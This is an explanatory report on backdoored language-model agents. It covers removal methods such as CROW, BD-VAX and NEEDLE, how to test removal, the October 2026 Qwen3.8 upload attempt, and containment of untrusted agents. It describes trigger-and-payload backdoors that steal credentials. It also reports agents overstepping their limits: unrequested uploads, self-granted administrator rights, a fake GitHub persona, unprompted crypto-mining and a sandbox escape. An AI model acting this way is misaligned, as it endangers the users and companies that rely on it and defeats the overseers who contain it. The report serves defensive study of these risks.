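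The result is less helpful to a defender who has only a suspect checkpoint. Reconstructing the rule takes as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the backdoor. A defender usually has such inputs only after an incident or a successful search for the trigger. The theorem also doesn't cover a supplier who writes to the weights directly. Kaneko cites a construction by Draguns and colleagues in which a secret key placed in the weights this way can stay hidden.

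## Removing a backdoor once it is suspected

Anyone who suspects that a model has a backdoor can stop using it, which is usually the best choice for a customer who can download a similar model elsewhere. A developer who has spent months training a model has more reason to try to keep it. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, and training the model on an unrelated habit, such as talking like a pirate, can suppress a backdoor that later returns. Researchers have therefore designed methods specifically for removing backdoors. Depending on the method, the defender needs the trigger, a clean copy of the model, some clean data, or only the suspect weights.

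### Without the trigger

A defender who has only the model's weights can damage them slightly, hoping that this weakens the backdoor more than the useful abilities. Two ways to do this are quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few values, and magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero.

A defender who has a clean copy of the model could use it instead. If the suspect model has since learned something valuable, the defender can average the two sets of weights or train the suspect model to imitate a clean one. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that averaging left an attack success rate of about 25% and that one imitation method left a rate of about 44%.

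Clean data allows more selective pruning. In fine-pruning, the defender runs the model on clean examples and removes the neurons that stay inactive, since ordinary work doesn't need them and the trigger might. A short round of training on clean examples then repairs any damage to the model's ordinary performance. In the office assistant that orders lasagne, the neurons for lunch orders would stay inactive on clean data about room bookings, so pruning would remove them. The method fails if the backdoor uses neurons that also do ordinary work.

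Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, use clean data differently. They observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's activations change more abruptly from one layer to the next. Their method trains the model to keep these changes small, by minimising

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(h_t^{(l)},\,h_t^{(l-1)}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the list of activations for token $t$ after layer $l$, $N$ is the number of layers and $T$ is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the loss is zero if the direction never changes. The defender has no triggered inputs, so CROW imitates their effect by nudging the activations of clean inputs to raise this loss. It then trains the model on the sum of the ordinary language loss and $\alpha$ times the loss on the nudged inputs. A larger $\alpha$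 suppresses backdoors more strongly but reduces the model's ability more.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, describe BD-VAX, which lets the defender create the missing comparison:

1. Make two copies of the suspect model. Train one on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus a backdoor of the defender's own.
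2. Subtract the weights of the first copy from those of the second. Any older backdoor was in both copies and largely cancels out, which leaves the changes that planted the new one.
3. Repeat this with different triggers and payloads, six times in the main tests.
4. Find the groups of weights that changed most, and most consistently, across the six comparisons.
5. Reset those weights in the suspect model and repair it with 200 clean examples.

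The comparisons show where this model tends to store new backdoors. BD-VAX works if the attacker's backdoor is in the same places.

Li and Kim compared these methods on Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using backdoors that made the models refuse ordinary requests. Before treatment, the models refused more than 80% of triggered prompts, averaged over five types of attack. The table gives the average after treatment.

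| Method | What the defender needs | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Weights only | 44% | 68% |
| Magnitude pruning | Weights only | 66% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning | Clean data | 83% | 88% |
| Fine-pruning | Clean data | 46% | 62% |
| CROW | Clean data | 51% | 68% |
| BD-VAX | Clean data and several training runs | 7% | 26% |

The figures for CROW are far worse than those its inventors, Min and colleagues, published. They reported average attack success rates of 4.7% and 7.0% for refusal backdoors in the same two models, after less than four minutes of training on 100 clean examples. Li and Kim attribute much of the difference to the learning rate. CROW's original setting is five to ten times higher than usual for this kind of training, and CROW became much less effective when they lowered it to a standard value. Plain fine-tuning at the high rate also weakened the backdoor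 considerably. Some of CROW's success therefore seems to come from changing the weights a lot, which also made pirate training more effective.

Li and Kim also suggest why pruning failed. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. In a 7-billion-parameter model where they knew which changes came from the poisoning, undoing all the changes to the MLP parts removed the backdoor, while undoing those to the attention parts did not. But the backdoor survived if they undid the changes to fewer than 12 consecutive MLP parts. The model stored many copies of the link between trigger and payload, so removing a few suspicious neurons would leave other copies working.

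*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* seems to contradict this. It reports cutting attack success by more than 95% on six open models by intervening on only 0.1% of neurons, while keeping 97% of normal performance. The method searches for tokens that act like a trigger, then prunes the neurons most closely tied to their effect. The backdoors it was tested on made models comply with harmful requests, and switching off refusals may depend on fewer neurons than producing a new behaviour does. The search also depends on the defender having guessed this kind of payload.

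BD-VAX has a similar weakness. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's trigger "BadMagic" produces "You are stupid!", and one of the defender's practice backdoors links "PurpleWolf" to "You are garbage!". A real defender might not guess an output so close to the attacker's. The consistency measure also added little. In one test, choosing weights only by the average size of their changes left the backdoor with a success rate of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score, though the full score preserved slightly more ability. Using six practice backdoors instead of one lowered the success rate from 41% to 11%.

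### With a known trigger

If a defender learns the trigger from an incident or from a scanner such as Microsoft's, the simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on ordinary requests that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers.

Another approach, gradient ascent, trains the model away from the payload without specifying what it should do instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can fail in a classifier. Let $z_k$ be the classifier's score for category $k$, $p_k$ the probability it assigns to that category, and $y^*$ the attacker's chosen category. One step of size $\eta$ on the scores changes them by

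$$\Delta z_{y^*} = -\eta\,(1-p_{y^*}), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p_k \quad (k \neq y^*)$$

Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier assign a probability of 90% to sports, 7% to business, 2% to science and 1% to world news. Gradient ascent lowers the sports score and raises the business score fastest, even if the article is about a war. The trigger may then produce "business" instead of "sports". As with rerouted backdoors, the usual attack success rate would not show the change.

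Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. They tested this only on classification tasks, which have few possible answers. An agent has far more ways to misbehave after a trigger.

Knowing one trigger might also help against others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore a trigger for German text also suppressed a separate trigger for French, while training on clean text alone did not. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor, train it away and hope that an unknown one disappears too. Huang and colleagues removed most of their surviving agent backdoors this way.

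The transfer was weakest for the two backdoors whose payloads most resemble a memorised command. Each produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them. All eight triggers also consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that form. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that transfer failed in a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. The defenders planted and fully removed their own association, but the attacker's backdoor persisted.

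### Removing a direction from the weights

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that requires the trigger but no further training. NEEDLE edits the weights so that the layers it changes stop adding anything along the backdoor's direction, rather than steering the activations while the model runs.

To find the direction, the defender runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and subtracts the average activations. After a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, this gives a direction $b$ for each layer. The attention and MLP parts of a layer each have a matrix $W$ that writes their output into the activations. The basic edit, called a projection, is

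$$W' = W - b\,(b^{\top}W)$$

The term $b^{\top}W$ measures how much the matrix writes along $b$, and the edit subtracts exactly that much. For example, take

$$b = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $b^{\top}W = (2,\ 3)$, and the edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.8\\1.6&2.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

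Now $b^{\top}W' = (0,\ 0)$, so this matrix can't write along $b$ whatever its input.

Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so the basic edit also weakens refusals. NEEDLE estimates four refusal directions, collects them as the columns of a matrix $R$, and uses only the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

$$W^{(1)} = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = b - RR^{\top}b$$

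Suppose the example has one refusal direction, $(1, 0)$, so that the first row of $W$ controls refusals. The basic edit changed that row from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.8, -0.8)$. With the refusal direction protected, $u = (0,\ 0.8)$ and

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1.5&-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is unchanged, and $b^{\top}W^{(1)}$ is still zero. The second row has to change more to compensate, and the change is larger when the backdoor and refusal directions are closer together. NEEDLE applies this edit from layer 12 to layer 34, adding a small correction at each layer for the effects of earlier edits.

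In a test on one model, the basic edit increased harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points, while the full method, which includes the protection, increased them by 5.8.

### How NEEDLE compares with other methods

Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Each backdoor had one of three payloads: insulting the user, refusing an ordinary request or inserting a fake secret key into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year, so there were six backdoored versions of each model.

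They compared NEEDLE with fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger inserted ("overwriting" in the table), CROW and BD-VAX. The table shows averages over the six versions. Capability is the relative loss on standard benchmarks, where a negative number means an improvement. The next column shows the percentage-point change in harmful responses to 749 harmful requests. The last column shows the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts moved from those of the backdoored model.

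| Model | Method | Attack success | Capability lost | Harmful responses | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 99.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 0.54 |
| Gemma | Overwriting | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 0.73 |
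| Qwen | None | 99.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | Overwriting | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success on both models, but three of the four methods it was compared with were not given the trigger. The fairest comparison is with overwriting, which also uses the trigger, and NEEDLE's advantage over it comes entirely from the code backdoors. NEEDLE reduced attack success to zero on all four models with code backdoors, while overwriting left it at 84–91.5%. On the other eight models, attack success averaged 0.4% after overwriting and 5.0% after NEEDLE.

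Overwriting probably failed on code because few of its training examples would have activated the backdoors. The backdoors required both the trigger and a request for code, but the overwriting examples were general requests with the trigger added. NEEDLE, by contrast, estimated its direction from coding requests. A defender who knew the full condition could also overwrite with coding requests, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

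Overwriting did more harm to safety when the payload was a refusal. In one such Qwen model, it raised the rate of harmful responses from 4.4% to 23.4%, while NEEDLE raised it only to 6.9%. Refusal backdoors were also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. Attack success remained at 11.5% and 15.5% on the two Qwen models that had them, because the direction NEEDLE has to remove largely coincides with the behaviour it has to protect.

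The apparent safety improvement on Qwen comes mostly from one model, whose harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. Harmful responses from the other five rose by an average of 1.2 points. Planting the backdoors had also damaged some models before any treatment. One Gemma model gave harmful responses to 64% of harmful requests before NEEDLE and 67% after. A small change in output therefore means that a model stayed close to its backdoored version, which may be much worse than the original. The damage from planting backdoors may also explain why fine-tuning often improved capability.

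Removing a backdoor can damage the model in other ways. In one Gemma model, CROW removed the code backdoor completely, but the score on a test of following instructions fell from 74% to 32%. A company would have little use for such a model as an office agent. The increase in harmful responses also matters because it could make a treated agent easier for other people to misuse.

NEEDLE also worked on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, where it lowered attack success from 100% to 0.5%, and on two 4-billion-parameter models whose backdoors came from training all the weights. These tests used only the insult payload and the "BadMagic" trigger. In the NEEDLE, CROW and BD-VAX experiments, no model had more than 13 billion parameters, the triggers were fixed words or phrases, and the payload was text instead of a command that a harness runs. It is unknown how well these methods would work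 on a large agent that uploads credentials when it infers something about its user.

### Judging whether the backdoor is gone

Most of these studies judge removal by the attack success rate on the planted trigger. Even if 200 triggered prompts produce no payload, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That rate would matter for an agent that encounters the trigger often.

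The scoring can also miss a payload that has changed. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as an insult if it contained certain words, including "stupid", so a treated model that wrote "You are an idiot" would have passed. For the refusal backdoors, the list included "sorry", which can appear in a good answer. Comparing the model's answers to the same requests with and without the trigger would catch more, including the shifted payloads that Chapagain and colleagues describe. The trigger should change the answers only in ways that its ordinary meaning explains.

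By that standard, NEEDLE's removal was incomplete inside at least one model. After the edit, triggered prompts no longer stood out along the backdoor direction, but they still produced somewhat more activity along the refusal directions than clean prompts did. The model therefore still responded to the trigger internally, though this doesn't show that the payload would return.

Testers also need to try more than one trigger, since other words can set off the same behaviour, and a model may contain a second backdoor that nobody suspects. Even a model that passes these tests can still have a backdoor that is easy to reactivate. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes an attack that reactivates backdoors in treated models through queries alone. It recommends testing how well a treated model resists reactivation.

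One such test is to give the model a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. As few as 50 poisoned examples brought back a high attack success rate after pruning, but the rate rose much more slowly after an edit that removed directions from the weights. The comparison did not include a model that had never had the backdoor, so it does not show how quickly the same examples would plant a new one. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether further training or renewed poisoning brings back the backdoors that NEEDLE removes.

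## What is known of such agents outside the laboratory

There is good evidence that criminals openly run harmful agents, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of somebody secretly planting a backdoor in a language model that other people used. The closest candidate is an upload that an Alibaba model attempted during a security test in October 2026, and its cause is disputed.

### What the lack of confirmed cases shows

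Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its technique for planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Microsoft sells security software and would have a fair chance of noticing a widespread attack, but a backdoor has no noticeable effects while it is dormant.

Even an active backdoor can be hard to recognise. If an agent uploads a company's access keys, the company may not find out until someone uses them. A phishing email or ordinary malware would explain the theft just as well. To trace it to the model's weights, an investigator needs a record of the agent's commands and enough of its original input to reproduce the behaviour.

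Suppose attackers have used backdoors successfully $k$ times, and investigators trace each attack to the weights with probability $d$. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody has confirmed a single one is

$$(1-d)^k$$

With $d = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this is about 37%. Nobody knows either number, but the example shows why the lack of cases is better evidence against frequent, clumsy attacks than against rare, targeted ones. Attackers may also have had little reason to train malicious agents, since hiding an instruction in a web page requires no training.

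### The Qwen upload attempt

Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers to keep their data in-house. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, disputes that this works. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own models to businesses and governments. It tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had been available since August and had more than three million downloads (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

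The test came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule for detecting malware that downloads a script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it. Instead, according to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

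The sandbox had no outside connection, so nothing reached Beijing. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, also notes that the upload command contained a fixed test string, not the file list or the network settings.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it reran the same prompt, the model wrote a normal detection rule. At that rate, a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such calls.

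The low rate does not help to decide whether there is a backdoor. If a share $p$ of calls contains a trigger, the payload follows a trigger with probability $a$, and the model makes the same kind of upload by accident on a share $b$ of the other calls, the overall rate is

$$r = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

A rate of one upload in 100,000 calls could come from a perfectly reliable backdoor whose trigger appears that often ($a = 1$, $p = 0.00001$, $b = 0$) or from a model with no backdoor that uploads by mistake that often ($p = 0$, $b = 0.00001$).

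The clean second run is slightly more informative. Several of the laboratory backdoors worked on at least 97% of triggered inputs. If the prompt had contained the trigger for a backdoor that reliable, a second run would have been clean only about 3% of the time. With a backdoor that works 20% of the time, it would have been clean 80% of the time. The trigger could also have been in something that appeared only in the first run, such as the output of one of the model's own commands. Syros and colleagues planted triggers of that kind.

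### What the follow-up tests measured

Cohere tried to find out what had triggered the upload by giving the model the beginning of its own command hundreds of times and letting it write the rest. Constantin reports that in 23–36% of these completions, the model used an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, although the sandbox contained none.

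Cohere then added a save-to-disk option to the download command. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on the company's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. An Alibaba file service was the most common of these hosts.

Most of the second increase follows from the first. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so the model wrote 23 times as many addresses. Assuming that watchlist hosts appeared only in completions with a web address, their share of those completions also doubled, from about 13% (0.5 out of 4) to 25% (23 out of 92), which the extra addresses don't explain.

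These tests also start after the model has begun a network command, so they can't show how often it would begin one on its own. Cohere says the original upload attempt happened without such help. To let others check, it released a recording of that run and a script for repeating the completions. Cornelißen notes that the recording stops before the result of the upload command, and the script only makes the model continue a text from shortly before the address.

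Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own replays in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the moment 64 times, starting after the test string and before the destination. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model produced 52 different host names, some invalid and some apparently on the local machine.

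The 64 answers contained 52 different names, so no name can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of the replays. This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor, where the model has memorised a command that includes the attacker's address. The replays kept everything that preceded the address in the original run, so such a model should have filled in the same address nearly every time. A looser sampling setting could have varied the answers somewhat, but probably not this much.

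Check Point also started some replays earlier, before the model had settled on an upload. Swapping the order of the tool names curl and wget in a harmless check changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. This looks more like a model continuing with whatever command the text makes most likely than like a response to a deliberate trigger. A trigger could depend on the order of two names, but that would be an odd choice.

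### Backdoor, training residue or a test of the rule

Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) describes a plausible way training could have caused it. Developers train agents on thousands of practice tasks in simulated computer environments and reward them for finishing. If many of those environments stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to upload files there by default and might occasionally do so without being asked.

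Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, said that the company's own models had also developed strange behaviors in training, including attempts to escape their sandboxes. This counts against reading the Beijing address as a sign of espionage. Several developers also argued against that reading, asking whether anyone would be suspicious of an American model that uploaded a file to Amazon's cloud. Among 64 addresses the model generated in Cohere's material, Cornelißen found Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders.

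Some security specialists proposed a third explanation, which is that the model was testing its detection rule. Franzen quotes one who writes such rules professionally and considers it normal to carry out a harmless version of the suspicious activity first, to see what it looks like in the logs. But the task asked only for a rule, and an upload is a poor test of a rule meant to catch a download followed by execution.

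The model's statement that it would use no tools fits confusion at least as well as deception. Cornelißen mentions a report in The Register that the same reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. What a model writes can also differ from what it does without any hidden intent. The SilentCall models never mentioned their uploads, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything.

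Another of Cohere's tests suggests a more general tendency to overstep. Working offline, the model tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside a private area. This behavior has no obvious connection to China or data collection.

Cohere competes with Alibaba, and its post also called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. This conflict of interest casts more doubt on Cohere's choice of what to test than on the recording, which outsiders can examine. Franzen points out that Cohere published no comparable results for Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi or its own models, so it is unknown whether Qwen does this more than others. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

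According to Сизов, one developer who was initially sceptical looked through the released material and concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had installed a backdoor. That conclusion seems right. The destinations varied and the payload was worthless, which makes it more likely that the behaviour was left over from training, although neither fact rules out a more complicated backdoor.

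### What evidence would settle it

Wes recommends separating four questions: whether the model started the action unprompted, where it tried to send the data, whether anything arrived, and what anyone intended. The October test recorded an unrequested action and a destination but found no successful transfer, and it provides hardly any evidence about intent.

Several kinds of further evidence could help to tell a planted backdoor from a habit left over from training:

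| Evidence | Result that would suggest a backdoor | Result that would suggest training residue |
|---|---|---|
| Many fresh runs, changing one detail at a time | Uploads cluster around one condition, such as a date or a company's name | Uploads remain rare, or become more common in any task that involves networking |
| The destination | The same working address each time, under the control of someone who wants the data | Varied, invalid or abandoned addresses, or ones used in training |
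| The content | Credentials or private files | Test strings and placeholders |
| Other models on the same tasks | Only Qwen attempts such uploads | Other models attempt them too, often to clouds familiar from their own training |
| Alibaba's training data | Examples that pair a condition with an upload | Practice tasks that reward saving files to Alibaba's cloud |

Fresh runs would be the most direct test, but a slow one. At the rate Cohere reported, a tester would probably need hundreds of thousands of runs to see a single upload, and many more to compare conditions. Starting from a half-written command would take far fewer runs, but it wouldn't test the decision that matters, which is whether the agent writes the command at all.

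Investigators could learn more quickly from the storage address. Franzen queried it after Cohere's announcement and received an error indicating that the storage container did not exist. It may have existed when Cohere ran its test, and Alibaba's records could show whether it did and who owned it. If the container never existed, deliberate data collection would be much less likely, but the address could still be harmful because somebody else might be able to register the name and receive later uploads.

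Outsiders have no trusted original to compare the weights with, because the developer is the one under suspicion. Alibaba could compare the released model with earlier versions and search the training data for the upload command, but outsiders would have to trust its account.

Even finding a reliable trigger would not identify a culprit. An Alibaba employee could have planted it, or an outsider could have done so by poisoning some of the training data. It might also be an accidental shortcut like those the TrojAI programme found in ordinary models.

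### Harmful actions that nobody planted

Other agents have done similar things, which makes the training explanation more convincing. Willison quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and asked the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It then created a second account and posed as another person who supported the change.

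An agent with a backdoor could do the same thing, but this agent was trying to complete the challenge it had been given. These incidents were also far more frequent than the Qwen upload, although hacking challenges encourage this kind of behaviour more than writing a detection rule does.

A research paper quoted on the discussion site Hacker News describes an agent that diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with tools. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that it is still difficult to find the most worrying behaviour before release. An unrequested network connection by itself is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, whoever developed the model.

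The cause may also lie outside the model. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had used these prompts to counter abuse. This is prompt injection by an online service, and an agent built on an American model could receive the same requests.

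The story and the Qwen incident involve the same corporate group, but neither is evidence for the other, because a request sent by a server doesn't show what is in a model's weights. An investigator who finds that an agent has sent out private data should check what the agent read beforehand.

### Agents that their owners run openly

The evidence is much firmer for agents whose owners use them to attack other people. These agents have no hidden trigger to find, and their attacks leave traces on the victims' systems and the attackers' servers.

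Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives an unusually direct view of such attacks because its researchers could see into the attackers' control panels. ARTEX is an AI platform for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). Criminals have increasingly adopted it, setting an objective and leaving the agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities and continue towards the goal, often with very little human involvement.

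Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible at the time. The platform is therefore widely available, but these figures don't measure the number of attacks or criminals, because one attacker may run several servers and some of the systems may belong to people doing authorised tests.

ARTEX also shows why safety training has trouble with this kind of misuse. A penetration tester and a criminal can give an agent the same objective and need it to run the same commands. They differ in whether the system's owner has given permission, which the agent may have no way to check. A model can therefore help with a crime even if nobody has removed its refusals or changed its weights.

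In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* described an attacker who was after money and used a group of agents to compromise thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours. Working together, the agents let a single attacker do this without recruiting a human team, which could perhaps have stolen as many.

The label "AI-assisted" is weaker evidence of a malicious agent. *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) uses it for attacks in November that came from 99 internet addresses and hit organisations in several industries and countries. The label covers both an attacker who asks a chatbot to improve a script and one who lets an agent choose the targets and carry out the break-ins, but only the second is running a malicious agent. To tell them apart, investigators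 need something like the control panels in the ARTEX case or logs of the agent's commands.

Much of this evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. That is a reason to be cautious about how common or autonomous the attacks are, but much less of a reason to doubt that they happen.

Scanners for hidden triggers don't help the target of such an attack, because the target doesn't have the agent's weights and can't test the agent before it arrives.

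## Limiting what an untrusted agent can do

A company that runs an agent itself may not know whether the weights contain a backdoor, but unlike the victims of other people's agents, it chooses which files the agent can read, which passwords it can use and which servers it can reach. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, advises companies to assume the model is "maximally malicious". Under that assumption, the main limit on the damage is the tools and access the company gives the agent.

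Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all actions the agent can carry out. Whatever the weights contain,

$$\text{harm}(\theta) \leq \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{harm}(a)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the company can lower it without knowing the trigger or the payload. The limit applies even to a backdoor that no inspection could find. But $\mathcal{A}$ contains everything the agent can do, including anything the company allowed by mistake, and the harm includes what happens later when people use the agent's work.

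### One triggered agent and six measures

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the threat with an agent asked to set up a software project and get its tests to pass. A line of test output contains the name of a production database, prod-db-07. This name triggers the agent to send the company's cloud access key to the attacker's server in its next command. A different payload would download and run the attacker's program, which would be roughly like giving the attacker a remote login. The agent could realistically start with all the permissions of the programmer who uses it, since two popular open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, give agents access to commands, the network and credentials by default.

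A coding agent may need only one project's files and the ability to run its tests. If it has no other permissions, an attacker can't use it to delete backups or read other projects, but can still steal or damage this one. Permissions also tend to grow over time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews this access only at launch. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions at every request.

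The company can also keep the cloud key out of the agent's reach. The payload reads the key from the agent's session settings, so if the key isn't there, the command uploads an empty value. If the tests need cloud access, a separate service can hold the key and make a few permitted kinds of request for the agent. A triggered agent could still misuse this service while running, but the attacker would have no key to use afterwards. The agencies recommend temporary credentials that expire when the job ends. A stolen key that expires after 15 minutes is much less useful than one that works for a year, although an automated attack can do a lot in that time.

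Isolation means running the agent's commands in a container or virtual machine that holds only a copy of the project. A program that the agent downloads then can't search the programmer's other files, and deleting the container or virtual machine after the task removes anything the program installed. But isolation can fail. Zeng and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that its agents bypassed isolation controls in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. This was during internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence about how often an ordinary coding agent would escape. A short memorised command can't probe a container for a way out, but the program it downloads could exploit a flaw in the container software.

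Restricting outbound traffic can prevent that download. If the network allows connections only to the company's code host and a few software libraries, the agent can't reach the attacker's server. The lack of an outside connection also stopped the Qwen upload in Cohere's test. An attacker who expects an allowlist can choose a destination that is probably on it. Anyone can open an account with a large code host or cloud storage service, so a company that allows the whole service also allows uploads to the attacker's account. Allowing only named projects or storage containers closes much of this gap.

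Logging can limit the damage from the upload, though it doesn't stop it. From a record of commands and network connections, the company can see that it has to cancel the key. If the log also includes everything the agent read, investigators have text containing the trigger, which NEEDLE and several other removal methods require. The agent must not be able to alter this record. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also warn that agents produce very large and repetitive logs, so an upload could go unnoticed for weeks unless software searches for it.

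Human approval can prevent the upload, because a reviewer who sees a command that sends a cloud key to an unknown address will probably refuse it. The reviewer has to see the command itself, not just the agent's description, because the SilentCall models never mentioned their uploads. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Their examples include outbound network traffic, system resets and deletion of critical records. A reviewer might still approve a malicious download disguised as the installation of a software library.

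These measures provide more protection together, because the upload fails if any of them works. Suppose the agent can reach the key one time in ten, the network is open one time in ten and the reviewer is careless one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the upload succeeds once in a thousand attempts. They may not be independent, though, because a programmer frustrated with a difficult task might switch off all the restrictions at once.

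### The costs of containment

As Rescorla points out, the capabilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. For example, an agent needs internet access to look up documentation, and permission to change a production database to repair it. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. That would rule out much of what people want agents for, such as handling email or paying invoices. The agencies also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have evidently accepted more risk than this advice allows.

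If an agent issues 400 commands a day and a person needs 20 seconds to read each one, reviewing them takes about 2.2 hours a day, and nearly all of them are harmless. Users may well switch to automatic approval, as Pallakonda and colleagues expect. The agencies give no figures for how often tired reviewers approve dangerous commands, so it is hard to say how much protection human approval still provides after the first few days.

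Software can reduce the work by approving routine commands itself. If it passes on only one command in 50, the reviewer has eight to read, which takes less than three minutes. But a payload that resembles a routine command never reaches the reviewer. The agencies' advice to classify actions by potential impact and reversibility helps with this problem, because a leak of a customer database is harder to undo than a mistaken edit to a project file.

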